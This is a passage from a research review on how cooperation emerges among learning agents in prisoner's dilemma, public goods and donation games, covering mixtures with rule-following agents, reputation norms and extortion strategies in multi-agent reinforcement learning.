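A tit-for-tat player may cooperate in response to a single cooperative neighbour. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter rule in *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, using a lattice of the same size and the same payoffs. Their hard conditional cooperators cooperate only if at least a fixed number of their neighbours, from 0 to 4, cooperated in the previous round.

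When these agents played on their own, starting from random moves, they ended in full cooperation at thresholds of 0, 1 or 2 and in full defection at 3 or 4. The starting odds are consistent with this. If each of four neighbours cooperates with probability 1/2, at least two cooperate 69% of the time, but at least three cooperate only 31% of the time.

Adding conditional cooperators with a threshold of 0 or 1 to a population of Q-learners raised total cooperation, but the whole increase came from the newcomers' own moves. The learners cooperated less than they did without the newcomers, and less still as the newcomers' share grew. They exploited the newcomers, who cooperated almost regardless of what the learners did. At a threshold of 2, the learners cooperated more at first, because they sometimes had to cooperate to keep a neighbour cooperating. Once conditional cooperators made up more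 than about 40% of the population and could meet each other's thresholds, the learners began to exploit them as well.

With a threshold of 3, conditional cooperators would all defect if there were no learners, yet adding some of them to the population raised cooperation, which peaked when they made up about 30% of it. At that share, the learners cooperated a great deal because they could not get their conditional neighbours to cooperate any other way. When conditional cooperators made up a larger share, the learners could no longer get them to cooperate.

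The failure occurs because too few conditional cooperators have enough learners as neighbours. Learners alone can meet a threshold of 3 only if they make up at least three of an agent's four neighbours. With random placement, 65% of conditional cooperators have that many when conditional cooperators make up 30% of the population, but only 8% do when they make up 70%. The rest depend on other conditional cooperators, which also cooperate only if enough of their neighbours do. The learners then stop cooperating because they gain nothing from it. At a threshold of 4, adding conditional cooperators lowered cooperation from the start.

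Rule-followers make learners more cooperative when the rule-followers respond to what the learners do and the learners can trigger that response without giving up too much payoff. When Zhao and colleagues raised the cost of cooperation above about 0.18 (a benefit-to-cost ratio below about 6.6), everyone defected, whether or not the population included conditional cooperators with a threshold of 3.

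### When every agent switches between rules

Both studies also tried populations in which every agent switched between the two rules at random. In each round, an agent followed the fixed rule with a certain probability and its Q-table otherwise, and it updated the table either way. The "share" of a rule in such a population is the probability that an agent follows it.

| Fixed rule in the mix | Permanently different agents | Agents that switch at random |
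|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 86% cooperation at an equal mix, more with a larger share | Close to 100% at shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, with large swings later |
| Conditional, threshold 0 to 2 | Rises steadily with the share | Higher than in the permanent mix up to a share of about 85% |
| Conditional, threshold 3 | Peaks at a share of about 30%, then declines gradually | Drops from 75% to 25% at a share of about 33%, and to almost nothing at about 41% |
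| Conditional, threshold 4 | Declines with the share | Collapses at a share of about 13% |

Switching thus helped where the fixed rule was easy to satisfy, and made failure more sudden where it was not. Sheng and colleagues attribute the first effect to switching breaking up the pairs of neighbouring learners that hold cooperation back in a permanent mixture. The calculation for tit-for-tat neighbours cannot fully explain the result, because at a share of 25% an agent has on average only one neighbour playing tit-for-tat in a given round, which should be too few. The learned strategies probably helped, because agents in this mixture had learned to cooperate when at least two of their neighbours did.

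The sudden collapses may have a related cause. In a permanent mixture, some parts of the lattice happen to contain few conditional cooperators, and cooperation can survive there after it has failed elsewhere. If all agents switch with the same probability, no part of the lattice has a lasting advantage, so the whole population tends to shift at once. At a threshold of 3, Zhao and colleagues saw clusters of cooperators take over the lattice at a share of 30%, stay small at 40% and fail to form at 50%. Very close to 33%, the same settings could lead to either high or low cooperation.

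The swings in the tit-for-tat mixture began when agents following their Q-tables tried defecting and got higher payoffs in the short run. Other agents then defected too, until tit-for-tat replies lowered the defectors' payoffs and they returned to cooperation. Permanent and switching populations can therefore have the same average composition but behave quite differently, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

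Agents that could choose their own rule did not reliably find a good mixture. In a third version of both studies, an agent switched rules whenever it earned less than in the previous round. With tit-for-tat, this produced nearly full cooperation, and agents used the two rules about equally often. With conditional cooperation, 50% to 60% of agents followed the fixed rule at any time. At a threshold of 3, that share caused cooperation to disappear, although a share of 30% would have sustained it.

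### Learners and imitators with memory

*A memory-based spatial evolutionary game* (Pi, Feng and Deng, 2024) combined Q-learning with payoff imitation, but only in populations whose agents switch between the two. In each round, a Q-learner became an imitator with probability p, and an imitator became a Q-learner with probability q. The long-run share of Q-learners is q/(p + q), or two thirds if p = 0.4 and q = 0.8. The simulations used a 50 × 50 lattice and a small-world network of 2,500 agents, in which most links are local and some are long. Raising q while holding p constant increased cooperation on both networks.

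This result is limited evidence about the prisoner's dilemma because the agents played the snowdrift game, in which cooperating with a defector gives a higher payoff than defecting against it. In the main comparison, a cooperator received 0.4 against a defector, while two defectors received nothing, so a learner surrounded by defectors had an immediate reason to cooperate. Pi and colleagues also compared the mixture mainly with populations of pure imitators, which does not show that it would outperform a population of learners. They did not report cooperation separately for the learners and imitators in the mixture.

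Longer memory increased cooperation in a population of pure imitators, in some cases to full cooperation, but reduced it when half the agents were learners. Each agent's payoff was a weighted sum over its last M rounds, with older rounds counting less. Pi and colleagues conclude that memory inhibits cooperation among learners. A possible reason is that a learner credits the whole sum to its latest move, which makes that move's own effect harder to identify. With ten rounds of memory and a weight that falls by 10% per round, the latest round accounts for only 15% of the total weight.

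### How much depends on the network and the settings

Even in unmixed populations, the cooperation rate depends on details of the learner. Q-learners alone cooperated 29% of the time in the study by Sheng and colleagues and 47% in that by Zhao and colleagues, although both used the same game, lattice size, learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate. The main difference was that each learner in the later study knew only the total number of cooperators among itself and its neighbours, and not its own last move separately. This change raised cooperation by 18 percentage points, so mixed populations need to be compared with the unmixed baseline from the same study.

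The same learning parameters can have opposite effects on cooperation in different settings. Cooperation required a low learning rate and a high discount factor in the public goods study, but a higher learning rate and a lower discount factor increased it in the mixed population that Pi and colleagues studied.

The four-neighbour lattice also suits Q-learners. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, tested populations of only Q-learners, with 1 to 12 neighbours each, in the same kind of prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation peaked at three neighbours. With twelve, an agent's table has many more rows to learn, and agents typically cooperated for a single round before defecting again. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the hubs hardly cooperated, whereas under imitation hubs are usually the most cooperative agents. More neighbours should also weaken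 the effect of tit-for-tat, because each tit-for-tat player copies any given neighbour less often. If all n neighbours play tit-for-tat, the calculation above requires a b/c ratio above n/0.9. With twelve neighbours, that threshold is 13.3, which is higher than the ratio of 11 in these studies.

The form of the fixed rule also matters. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the strict threshold with a smooth probability, the peak at a threshold of 3 disappeared from the permanent mixture. Under the smooth rule, an agent with this threshold still defects 12% of the time when all four neighbours cooperate, so the learners' efforts earn them less.

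Other mixtures have reduced cooperation. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) combined two kinds of imitation and found that adding agents that followed a replicator rule lowered total cooperation across the full range of prisoner's dilemma payoffs. *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games* (2017) mixed imitators with "innovative" agents, which do not copy others, and found that the innovators harmed cooperation among the imitators at intermediate levels of temptation.

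### Copying others or judging one's own options

Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, give a more general account of what separates imitators from other agents. They call a rule extrinsic if an agent changes its move by comparing the current payoffs of members of the population, as under the Fermi rule. A rule is intrinsic if the agent uses only its own payoffs. One example is introspection, the rule used by the players in Couto and colleagues' work, in which an agent compares its current payoff with what it would have earned from its other move.

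Suppose four agents play a public goods game with r = 5, and three of them contribute 1 each. Every agent receives 3 × 5 / 4 = 3.75 from the pool, so the contributors net 2.75 and the defector 3.75. A contributor that compares itself with the defector sees a gap of 1, and with K = 0.5 it copies the defection with probability 0.88. But defecting would shrink the pool and leave that agent with only 2.50, a loss of 0.25. An introspective agent takes this loss into account and switches with probability 0.38.

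The paper's central theorem says that under an extrinsic rule, the long-run average share of cooperators cannot exceed one half. It holds under these conditions:

- Agents choose between two moves in a well-mixed population, so there is no lattice or other network.
- Whenever both moves are present, every defector earns more than every cooperator.
- Random changes of move favour neither cooperation nor defection.
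- The rule has no bias of its own. If all payoffs were equal, their size would not matter, and starting with more cooperators would never lead to fewer in the next step.

The proof begins with a population in which all payoffs are equal. The two moves are then interchangeable, so each has an average share of one half. Giving defectors higher payoffs can only make a change towards defection more likely and a change towards cooperation less likely. The last condition ensures that cooperation's disadvantage at each step carries over to the long-run average.

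None of these conditions requires the agents to differ, so the ceiling also applies to identical imitators. Copying causes a separate problem when agents do differ. If one agent gets back 1.25 for each unit it contributes and another gets back 0.5, the second loses by copying the first, however well the first is doing. Foster and colleagues make this point informally, but the theorem does not prove it. In their main examples, agents contribute different amounts but get the same return per unit. If returns differed, a contributor with a high return might earn more than some defectors, and the theorem would no longer apply.

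The paper does not prove that intrinsic rules do better. In the public goods game, introspection raises cooperation above one half only if r, the multiplier on contributions, is greater than the number of players, N. An agent then gets back more than it contributes, so a selfish agent faces no dilemma. Foster and colleagues calculated exact results for populations of 2 to 8 agents. They tested two extrinsic rules in 28,000 settings each, and neither raised cooperation above one half in any of them. Introspection did so in 90% of the settings with r above N and in none with r below N. Simulations with up to 100 agents showed the same threshold.

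The ceiling therefore does not explain why Q-learners on the lattice cooperated at r = 3.29 in a five-player game. An introspective agent would mostly defect there, because it considers only the current round. Q-learners also judge their own options, but they count later rewards, so a response from their neighbours is valuable to them. The ceiling also need not apply to imitators on a lattice, since cooperators in a cluster may earn more than defectors elsewhere.

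Foster and colleagues also calculated the level of cooperation in a mixed population of eight agents. Some were introspective and the rest followed the Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. When r was above N, cooperation rose above one half if enough agents were introspective, and more of them were needed when the Moran agents responded strongly to payoffs. When r was below N, adding introspective agents lowered cooperation.

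## Reputation among agents that learn from their own payoffs

Agents in the lattice studies responded to what their neighbours had done. With indirect reciprocity, agents can also respond to a stranger's reputation. Evolutionary theory predicts which assessment norms can sustain cooperation, but it usually assumes that agents imitate each other. Agents that learn only from their own payoffs often fail to cooperate under the same norms.

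### How assessment norms differ

Under Stern Judging, an agent's new reputation depends on its action and the other agent's reputation. An agent earns a good reputation by helping a good agent or refusing to help a bad one, and a bad reputation by refusing to help a good agent or helping a bad one. Image scoring considers only the action, so helping always earns a good reputation and refusing always earns a bad one, even when the other agent is a known defector.

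Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, compare these two norms with Simple Standing and Shunning. All four treat dealings with good agents alike: helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. They differ in how they treat dealings with bad agents:

| Norm | Reputation after helping a bad agent | Reputation after refusing a bad agent | Gain from refusing instead of helping |
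|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | c + fb |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | c |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | c |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | c − fb |

The last column follows from the payoffs of the donation game. A share f of the agents are discriminators, which help agents with a good reputation and refuse the rest. All other agents ignore reputation. Refusing saves an agent c immediately and also changes its reputation. In its next encounter, a good reputation brings it b if the partner is a discriminator. With b = 5, c = 1 and only discriminators in the population, an agent gains 6 by refusing a bad agent under Stern Judging but loses 4 by doing so under image scoring.

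Under image scoring, agents therefore do best by helping everyone, including defectors. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, say the norm is unstable because an agent that defends itself against defectors damages its own reputation. As agents that help everyone replace the discriminators, f falls. Helping a good agent instead of refusing it gains fb − c under all four norms, so once f drops below c/b, defecting yields a higher payoff and cooperation collapses.

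Stern Judging avoids this because an agent that refuses to help a bad agent both keeps c and earns a good reputation. Evolutionary theory predicts that no other strategy can invade a population of discriminators under this norm. Shunning is less successful because anyone who meets a bad agent gets a bad reputation whatever they do, so a few mistakes can spoil many reputations. But none of the norms rules out a population of pure defectors. In such a population f is 0, so an agent that helps loses c and gets nothing in return.

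### Q-learners under Stern Judging

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested whether selfish learners would discover how to use this norm. They trained 10 Q-learners for 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each, and repeated this with 20 random seeds. In every encounter, both agents decided whether to cooperate. A central judge then used Stern Judging to assign each a reputation of 1 or 0, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The agents had to learn what these labels meant.

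Cooperation among the learners reached only about 40% at a b/c ratio of 10, estimated from the payoffs in the second half of training. At a ratio of 5, Stern Judging made almost no difference compared with a norm that gives everyone a bad reputation whatever they do. Models based on imitation predict 70% to 75% cooperation for 10 agents at this ratio under Stern Judging.

One reason is that the learners easily fall into mutual defection, which is stable. Helping a good agent raises a learner's payoff only if more than a share c/b of the other agents discriminate, the same threshold as in Wolfe and Plotkin's condition for direct reciprocity. When b/c is 5, at least two of a learner's nine possible partners must discriminate. When b/c is 10, one is enough, which may be why some cooperation appeared at that ratio. Early in training, the agents' behaviour changes too quickly for reputations to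 predict much, and the learners mostly settled on defecting against everyone regardless of reputation.

The agents also have to agree on what the labels mean. If everyone cooperates with agents labelled 1 and defects against those labelled 0, Stern Judging gives everyone the label 1 and they all cooperate. If everyone follows the opposite rule, they all get the label 0 and still cooperate. The choice between these rules is a convention, and a population split between them does badly. With five agents following each rule, the two camps have different labels and always defect against each other. An agent meets a member of its own camp in four out of nine encounters, so cooperation can't exceed 44%.

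Another difficulty may be that the learners can't see their own reputations. The paper describes their state as the partner's reputation alone, but it also describes strategies that depend on the agent's own reputation. If an agent's state doesn't include its own reputation, earning a good one doesn't move it to a state with a higher value, so the agent will struggle to learn that its reputation is worth anything.

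### Fixed agents and a reward for self-play

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies at a b/c ratio of 5. In the first, they seeded the population with fixed discriminators, which cooperate with agents labelled 1 and defect against those labelled 0. They trained the remaining agents for 50,000 episodes. Cooperation jumped once fixed discriminators made up 20% of the population, and the same share was enough in populations of other sizes.

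This agrees with the threshold of c/b, which is also 20% at this ratio. With two fixed discriminators among ten agents, 2/9, or 22%, of each learner's possible partners reward a good reputation, so the learner can gain by earning one even if every other learner still defects. The same calculation suggests that a ratio of 3 would require about a third of the population to be fixed discriminators, though the paper does not report seeding at that ratio.

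The fixed agents also determine which label means good, since they reward only agents labelled 1. The learners adopted the same rule, and the mirror-image rule disappeared. The learners didn't become unconditional cooperators, because Stern Judging gives a bad reputation to agents that cooperate with bad ones. Whether seeding works depends on the norm. If the norm always gives everyone a bad reputation, the fixed agents defect against everyone and give the learners no reason to cooperate.

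The second remedy, which Anastassacos and colleagues call introspection, changed the learners' reward to a weighted average of their actual payoff and the payoff they would have earned against a copy of themselves. If the self-play payoff has weight w, an agent that switches from defecting to cooperating with its own kind loses (1 − w)c in the actual encounter and gains w(b − c) in self-play. Its reward rises if w exceeds c/b, which is again 20% here. The arithmetic is the same as in evolutionary models where agents meet their own kind more often than by chance, a familiar way of supporting cooperation.

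With this reward alone, cooperation rose to at most 75%, although almost 90% of the learned strategies took reputation into account. Agents still disagreed about which label should earn cooperation. An agent that cooperates only with partners labelled 0 does as well against a copy of itself as one that cooperates only with partners labelled 1, so self-play doesn't favour either rule. The best weighting is uncertain because the paper gives its parameter as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another, and its text and formula are inconsistent about whether a higher value means more introspection.

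The two remedies worked better together. With the parameter at 0.6, seeding only 5% of the population was enough to reach at least 90% cooperation. The self-play reward made agents willing to cooperate, and the fixed agents showed them which label to cooperate with. But agents with this reward no longer learn from their own payoffs alone, so only the result from seeding alone shows purely selfish learners reaching high cooperation.

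### When the agents also assign the reputations

A central judge that always applies a good norm may not be available, so Anastassacos and colleagues let the agents judge each other. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent labelled each participant based on its action and its partner's reputation. The agents had to learn how to judge as well as how to act, but they earned no reward for judging.

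Without help, the learning agents quickly learned to defect against everyone, so labels could no longer distinguish cooperators from defectors. Agents then had no reason to respond to labels, and a judge gained nothing by assigning labels carefully. Even when the population was seeded with fixed discriminators, making up half of it, the learners cooperated with each other only 30% of the time. The self-play reward worked better than seeding, but the learners' strategies remained uncoordinated.

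Combining 50% fixed agents with the self-play reward produced 80% cooperation. The agents settled on the same norm 75% of the time, and that norm was image scoring, not Stern Judging. Image scoring is probably easier to learn because the judge can ignore the partner's reputation, which is unreliable while agents are still learning to judge.

Anastassacos and colleagues describe the combination of image scoring and discrimination as a stable equilibrium, but in evolutionary theory image scoring fails because agents that help everyone gradually replace the discriminators. The fixed agents may explain the difference. Half the population in this experiment can never stop discriminating, so a defector will always meet many agents that refuse to help it. The result therefore does not show that image scoring would last in a population made up only of learners.

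### Cooperation that leaves out a minority

Some agents can receive no help even when the cooperation rate is high. Smit and Santos divided a population into a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%, whose members were otherwise identical. In each encounter, only one agent, the donor, decided whether to help, and it could consider both reputation and group membership. A norm could judge dealings within a group differently from dealings between groups. Smit and Santos measured fairness by dividing the average payoff of the worse-off group by that of the better-off group.

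They first analysed all 65,536 combinations of a norm and a strategy for each group, at a b/c ratio of 5. In one kind of stable outcome, majority members helped only each other and minority members helped nobody. If there are no errors and every majority member has a good reputation, agents help in 81% of encounters, because both agents belong to the majority in 0.9 × 0.9 of them. But the minority earns nothing, so fairness is zero.

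If the majority always defects, minority members can't sustain cooperation even among themselves, but a defecting minority doesn't prevent the majority from cooperating. Group size helps to explain this difference. A minority member's next partner comes from its own group only 10% of the time, so a good reputation within the group brings an expected benefit of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 it gives up by helping. For a majority member, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

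The norms with both the highest cooperation and the highest fairness used Stern Judging or Simple Standing within and between groups, though not always the same one for both. Image scoring within groups led to a complete breakdown of cooperation. When it was used only between groups, cooperation could still be high if Stern Judging or Simple Standing applied within them. This combination could be useful where agents know little about outsiders' reputations, because image scoring doesn't require that information.

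Smit and Santos then replaced this analysis with simulations of 45 majority and 5 minority Q-learners, which they ran for 250,000 interactions with 50 seeds. Even at a b/c ratio of 10, several norms that were fair and cooperative in theory produced less cooperation, less fairness or both. Stern Judging came close to the theoretical levels. Results were less reliable when Stern Judging applied within groups and Simple Standing applied between them, with the runs falling into three patterns about equally often.

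They conclude that learners need a strict norm, perhaps because it makes the benefit of refusing bad agents easier to detect. If everyone discriminates at this ratio, refusing a bad agent gains 11 under Stern Judging but only 1 under Simple Standing, and the randomness of encounters makes the smaller gain much harder for a learner to detect. At lower ratios, even under Stern Judging, the outcome depended heavily on how many agents started with Q-values that favoured discriminating by reputation and ignoring group membership. Unlike fixed agents, these agents could later abandon that strategy.

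Stern Judging worked much better here than in the 2021 study, which found 40% cooperation at the same ratio. This may be partly because of how agents assigned credit. When an agent received help, it credited the benefit to its own latest act as a donor, which had determined its current reputation, so it did not have to discover the connection between helping and later being helped. But the studies also differ in population size, learning rate and whether one or both agents decide in each encounter, and no experiment has separated these effects.

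### Tracing how an act affects later rewards

Several studies from 2026 try to make reputation easier to learn from. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, focus on the problem of working out which acts led to which rewards. An agent's act affects what others report about the agent, which changes its reputation and therefore how later partners treat it. Ordinary learning methods use only the eventual rewards, which also depend on everyone else's acts.

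In their game, acts and reports can take any value between 0 and 1, so it is possible to calculate how strongly each affects the next. For a single later encounter, the effect of helping slightly more is approximately

−c + b × (change in report per unit of help) × (change in reputation per unit of report) × (change in partner's help per unit of reputation)

For example, if the three changes are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.4. With b = 5 and c = 1, each extra unit of help then gains the learner −1 + 5 × 0.4 = 1. The full method also includes longer paths, in which an act changes one agent's reputation, which in turn changes how others treat a third agent. The learner can't look inside the other agents, so it trains models of them from their public behaviour and uses those models in the calculation.

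Lin and colleagues tested a single learner against fixed opponents. They supplied the norm, and the learner had to work out how to act under it and what to report about others. In the main test, one opponent always defected and the other cooperated more when both its own and its partner's reputations were high. The learner earned 99% of a reference payoff based on full cooperation. Learners trained with the comparison methods ended up giving almost nothing, whatever their partner's reputation.

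Part of this success came from direct reciprocity. When no pair could meet more than once in an episode, the learner's payoff fell to 79% of the reference. It still helped others according to their reputations, but it sent the same report about everyone. In a separate test with populations of 5 to 30 agents, the learner learned only how to act, and its opponents used Stern Judging. It earned 93% to 95% of the reference.

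The method doesn't solve the problem of agreeing on a norm, because the fixed opponents already share one and keep rewarding a good reputation however badly the learner behaves at first. If every agent learned this way, early mutual defection might leave no reciprocity for any of them to detect. The paper does not test this case.

### Learning a norm together

Learning a norm from scratch is harder. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) attempt it in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a method called COOPER. Each agent keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0. Before an encounter, it updates its scores by combining them with those of its neighbours in a social network. Afterwards, it updates its partner's score using their last two encounters with each other. The agent learns how to make both updates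 while it learns how to act.

In populations of 10 learners, these agents cooperated in the donation game even at a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 1.7. They cooperated most on networks with a few highly connected agents and least when everyone was connected to everyone else. Ordinary policy-gradient learners without reputation ended up defecting even at a ratio of 5, which favours cooperation more. The results are averages over only six runs.

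Song and colleagues say that the norm emerges entirely from the rewards of the game, but their training objective also pulls each agent's scores towards the average of its neighbours'. This helps the agents reach the agreement that the 2021 learners failed to reach on their own. The agents also use their own history with a partner, so direct reciprocity may account for some of the cooperation. Cooperation did not emerge in a test without this history. Without the neighbours' scores, it dropped significantly but did not disappear.

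The learned behaviour doesn't look much like Stern Judging or image scoring. In fully connected networks, agents tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with, and to cooperate with those they had previously defected against. In networks with hubs, the hubs behaved similarly. Agents with few links cooperated only some of the time if they and their partner had both cooperated in their last encounter, and always cooperated otherwise. These agents have learned to cooperate, but it is less clear that they share a norm that rewards cooperators.

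Song and colleagues also gave the agents a norm and placed a single learner among nine fixed agents that normally defect but cooperate with anyone whose reputation is high enough. By cooperating, the learner raised its reputation and induced the others to cooperate with it. It then gave them better reputation scores, which spread through the network and led them to cooperate with each other. This reverses the seeding experiment, because here one learner moved a fixed population out of defection. It worked because the fixed agents were already willing to reward a good reputation.

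### Reputation that changes how agents learn

Two other studies use a given norm and change the learning process. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, place 10,000 Q-learners on a lattice. Cooperating raises an agent's reputation by a fixed amount and defecting lowers it by the same amount, so the norm is a gradual form of image scoring. Reputation then determines what the agents learn from. If R is the average reputation of an agent's four neighbours, between 0 and 1, its reward is

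(1 − R) × own payoff + R × average payoff of the neighbours

An agent learns only from its own payoff when its neighbours have the worst reputation, and only from their payoffs when they have the best.

The payoffs are equivalent to a donation game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by 1 + c. Cooperating with all four neighbours therefore lowers an agent's average payoff by c and raises the neighbours' average payoff by (1 + c)/4. If R is the average reputation nearby, the agent's reward increases when R(1 + c)/4 exceeds (1 − R)c, so R must exceed 4c/(1 + 5c). At c = 0.42, this threshold is about 0.54.

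This creates a feedback loop, because cooperation raises reputations and higher reputations make agents care more about their neighbours. When c was at most 0.42 (a benefit-to-cost ratio of at least 3.4), the population could reach full cooperation. At higher values of c, it switched abruptly to full defection. Near the boundary, at c = 0.47, some runs ended with about 80% cooperation and others with almost none, depending on whether clusters of cooperators survived the early spread of defection.

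Zhao and colleagues conclude that reputation can promote cooperation without directly rewarding it. The game payoffs don't directly reward cooperation, but the rewards the agents learn from do. In a reputable neighbourhood, an agent receives a higher reward for cooperating because its neighbours benefit, much as agents with moral rewards do. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether agents that learn from their own payoffs would come to value a good reputation.

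*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies Q-learners whose reputation controls how often they explore by making random moves. The lower an agent's reputation is relative to its neighbours', the more it explores. The norm for assigning reputation is again given, not learned, and depends on an agent's acts, though in some versions the agent's existing reputation determines how much an act counts. Reputation runs from 0 to 100, and the usual exploration rate is 2%. With the effect of reputation at its strongest setting, the formula gives an exploration rate of about 12% for an agent 50 points below its neighbours' average and 0.3% for one 50 points above.

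Cooperation rose when agents with bad reputations made random moves more often than agents with good reputations, and fell when the pattern was reversed. Agents with bad reputations mostly defect, so random moves give them a chance to try cooperating, whereas random moves would often make agents with good reputations defect when they would otherwise cooperate. Cooperation rose further when the norm gave extra credit to disreputable agents that cooperated and extra penalties to reputable agents that defected.

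Reputation also had a 60% weight in the agents' reward in the main simulations. When Li and colleagues removed it from the reward, the exploration effect remained, but overall cooperation was much lower. When reputation was the whole reward, nearly all agents cooperated, which is unsurprising because cooperating was the way to raise it. The game also gave agents less reason to defect than a donation game does, because an agent facing a defector got the same payoff whether it cooperated or defected.

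Neither of these lattice studies tests indirect reciprocity in the usual sense, because the agents make the same move against all four neighbours and so can't help a reputable neighbour while refusing a disreputable one. Reputation only changes their rewards or their exploration.

### Whether reputation needs punishment or partner choice

Dasgupta and Musolesi take the failure of the 2021 learners as evidence that reputation by itself is not a strong source of cooperation. They studied learning agents with different combinations of reputation, partner choice and punishment. An agent punishes another by giving up some of its own payoff to reduce the other's. Punishment can be direct, when an agent punishes its own partner, or third-party, when it punishes an agent for how that agent treated someone else.

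Punishing others lowers an agent's own payoff, so every agent would prefer to leave it to others, which creates a new dilemma. Reputation and partner choice can help if punishing defectors improves an agent's standing and attracts better partners. But an agent might also punish cooperators to make its competitors look worse, so Dasgupta and Musolesi allowed this unjust punishment too.

Direct punishment increased cooperation, and it worked better when combined with partner choice and reputation. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and using both led to the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. However, populations that used only direct punishment earned significantly more in total. Punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and its target, so the most cooperative population does not necessarily earn the most.

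These results show that other mechanisms can help, but they don't show that reputation always needs them. In Smit and Santos's study, learners came close to the predicted level of cooperation under Stern Judging without punishment or partner choice, though only when the b/c ratio was high and credit was assigned in a helpful way.

When partners are assigned at random, a selfish learner has no immediate use for information about their past moves, because defecting earns more in the current encounter whether a partner's reputation is good or bad. Stern Judging leaves this problem open, but partner choice seems to solve it, because even a learner that intends to defect can use the information to choose a partner.

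## Agents trained against a varied pool of opponents

A reputation gives an agent information about a stranger before they play. If the stranger has no reputation, the agent can still learn about it during the game, provided the game is long and the agent remembers enough of it. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. The agents came to cooperate with each other, although they couldn't choose partners and learned only from their own payoffs.

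The agents play 100 rounds of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round and mutual defection gives 0. Each learner is a small sequence model, a neural network that takes the game so far, in order, as input and outputs the next move. It plays half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed agent, which has one probability of cooperating in the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. These five probabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. The learner's input doesn't include which kind of opponent it faces.

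The payoffs imply that always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 7% of these fixed agents, so training against fixed agents alone would teach a learner mostly to defect. In the mixed pool, however, the learners ended up cooperating with each other.

Weis and colleagues then removed one feature of the training at a time, using 10 random seeds. Learners that trained only with another learner ended in mutual defection. So did learners that trained with the full mixture but were told at the start of each game either the fixed agent's exact probabilities or that their opponent was a learner. Cooperation required both varied opponents and learners that did not know whom they were facing.

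These results held for two training methods. One is advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method that also estimates how much reward to expect. The other, predictive policy improvement (PPI), is new. A PPI agent's network learns to predict how a game will continue, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds for each option, and then sets

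probability of a move ∝ predicted probability × e^(0.01 × simulated reward)

Suppose the network predicts each move with probability 1/2, and cooperating earns 10 more points in simulation. The agent then cooperates 52.5% of the time. The program retrains the network on all games played so far, so the next predictions include this small shift. The program repeats this cycle 30 times.

The test without fixed opponents also changed the PPI agents' pretraining. These agents normally pretrain on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, but in this test Weis and colleagues replaced those games with sequences of random moves. The A2C agents had no pretraining, so their failure is clearer evidence that the fixed opponents matter.

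### What extortion means

The explanation that Weis and colleagues give depends on extortion, a kind of strategy that Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered. An extortioner plays a fixed strategy that forces the relation

own payoff − P = χ × (opponent's payoff − P)

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. The relation holds whatever the opponent does.

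In the game above, P is 0. An agent can extort with a factor of 2 by cooperating 80% of the time after the opponent cooperated and never after it defected. If the opponent cooperates in a share x of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 0.8x of them. The extortioner earns 2x − 0.8x = 1.2x per round, and the opponent earns 1.6x − x = 0.6x. The opponent always gets half as much as the extortioner, but both earn the most when the opponent cooperates in every round, with 0.6 for the opponent and 1.2 for the extortioner. An opponent that cares only about its own payoff should therefore cooperate in every round. Press and Dyson's example uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a factor of 3. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner earns about 3.73 and the opponent 1.91, whereas mutual cooperation would pay each of them 3.

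An extortioner therefore reciprocates, but not fully. Its probability of cooperating is 0.8 higher after its opponent cooperates than after its opponent defects, above Wolfe and Plotkin's threshold of c/b, here 0.5. If it lowered this difference to 0.4, the opponent would do better to defect, and both would earn nothing. Extortion thus gives a selfish agent a reason to reciprocate, as long as its opponent adapts.

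### From adapting to extorting to cooperating

Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against random fixed strategies, then tested it against specific ones. Within a single game, the agent worked out how its opponent behaved and switched to the best reply. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change during a game, so the agent can adapt only by using the record of moves so far. This is called in-context adaptation, and language models do something similar when they learn a task from examples in a prompt.

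Next, Weis and colleagues froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, so always defecting would have led it to defect too. The new agent learned to extort it instead. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round and its A2C counterpart about 1.25. The PPI extortioner earned more than its victim but less than the 1 per round that mutual cooperation yields. The researchers don't know whether the frozen PPI agent was harder to exploit or the A2C agent found a better way to exploit its opponent. The A2C agent's behaviour was irregular and looked less like textbook extortion.

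Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Two extortioners whose strategies are fixed end up with the payoff for mutual defection, as Chen and Fu (2023) point out in *Outlearning extortioners*. In the example, each returns only 80% of the other's cooperation, so cooperation dies out and both earn 0.

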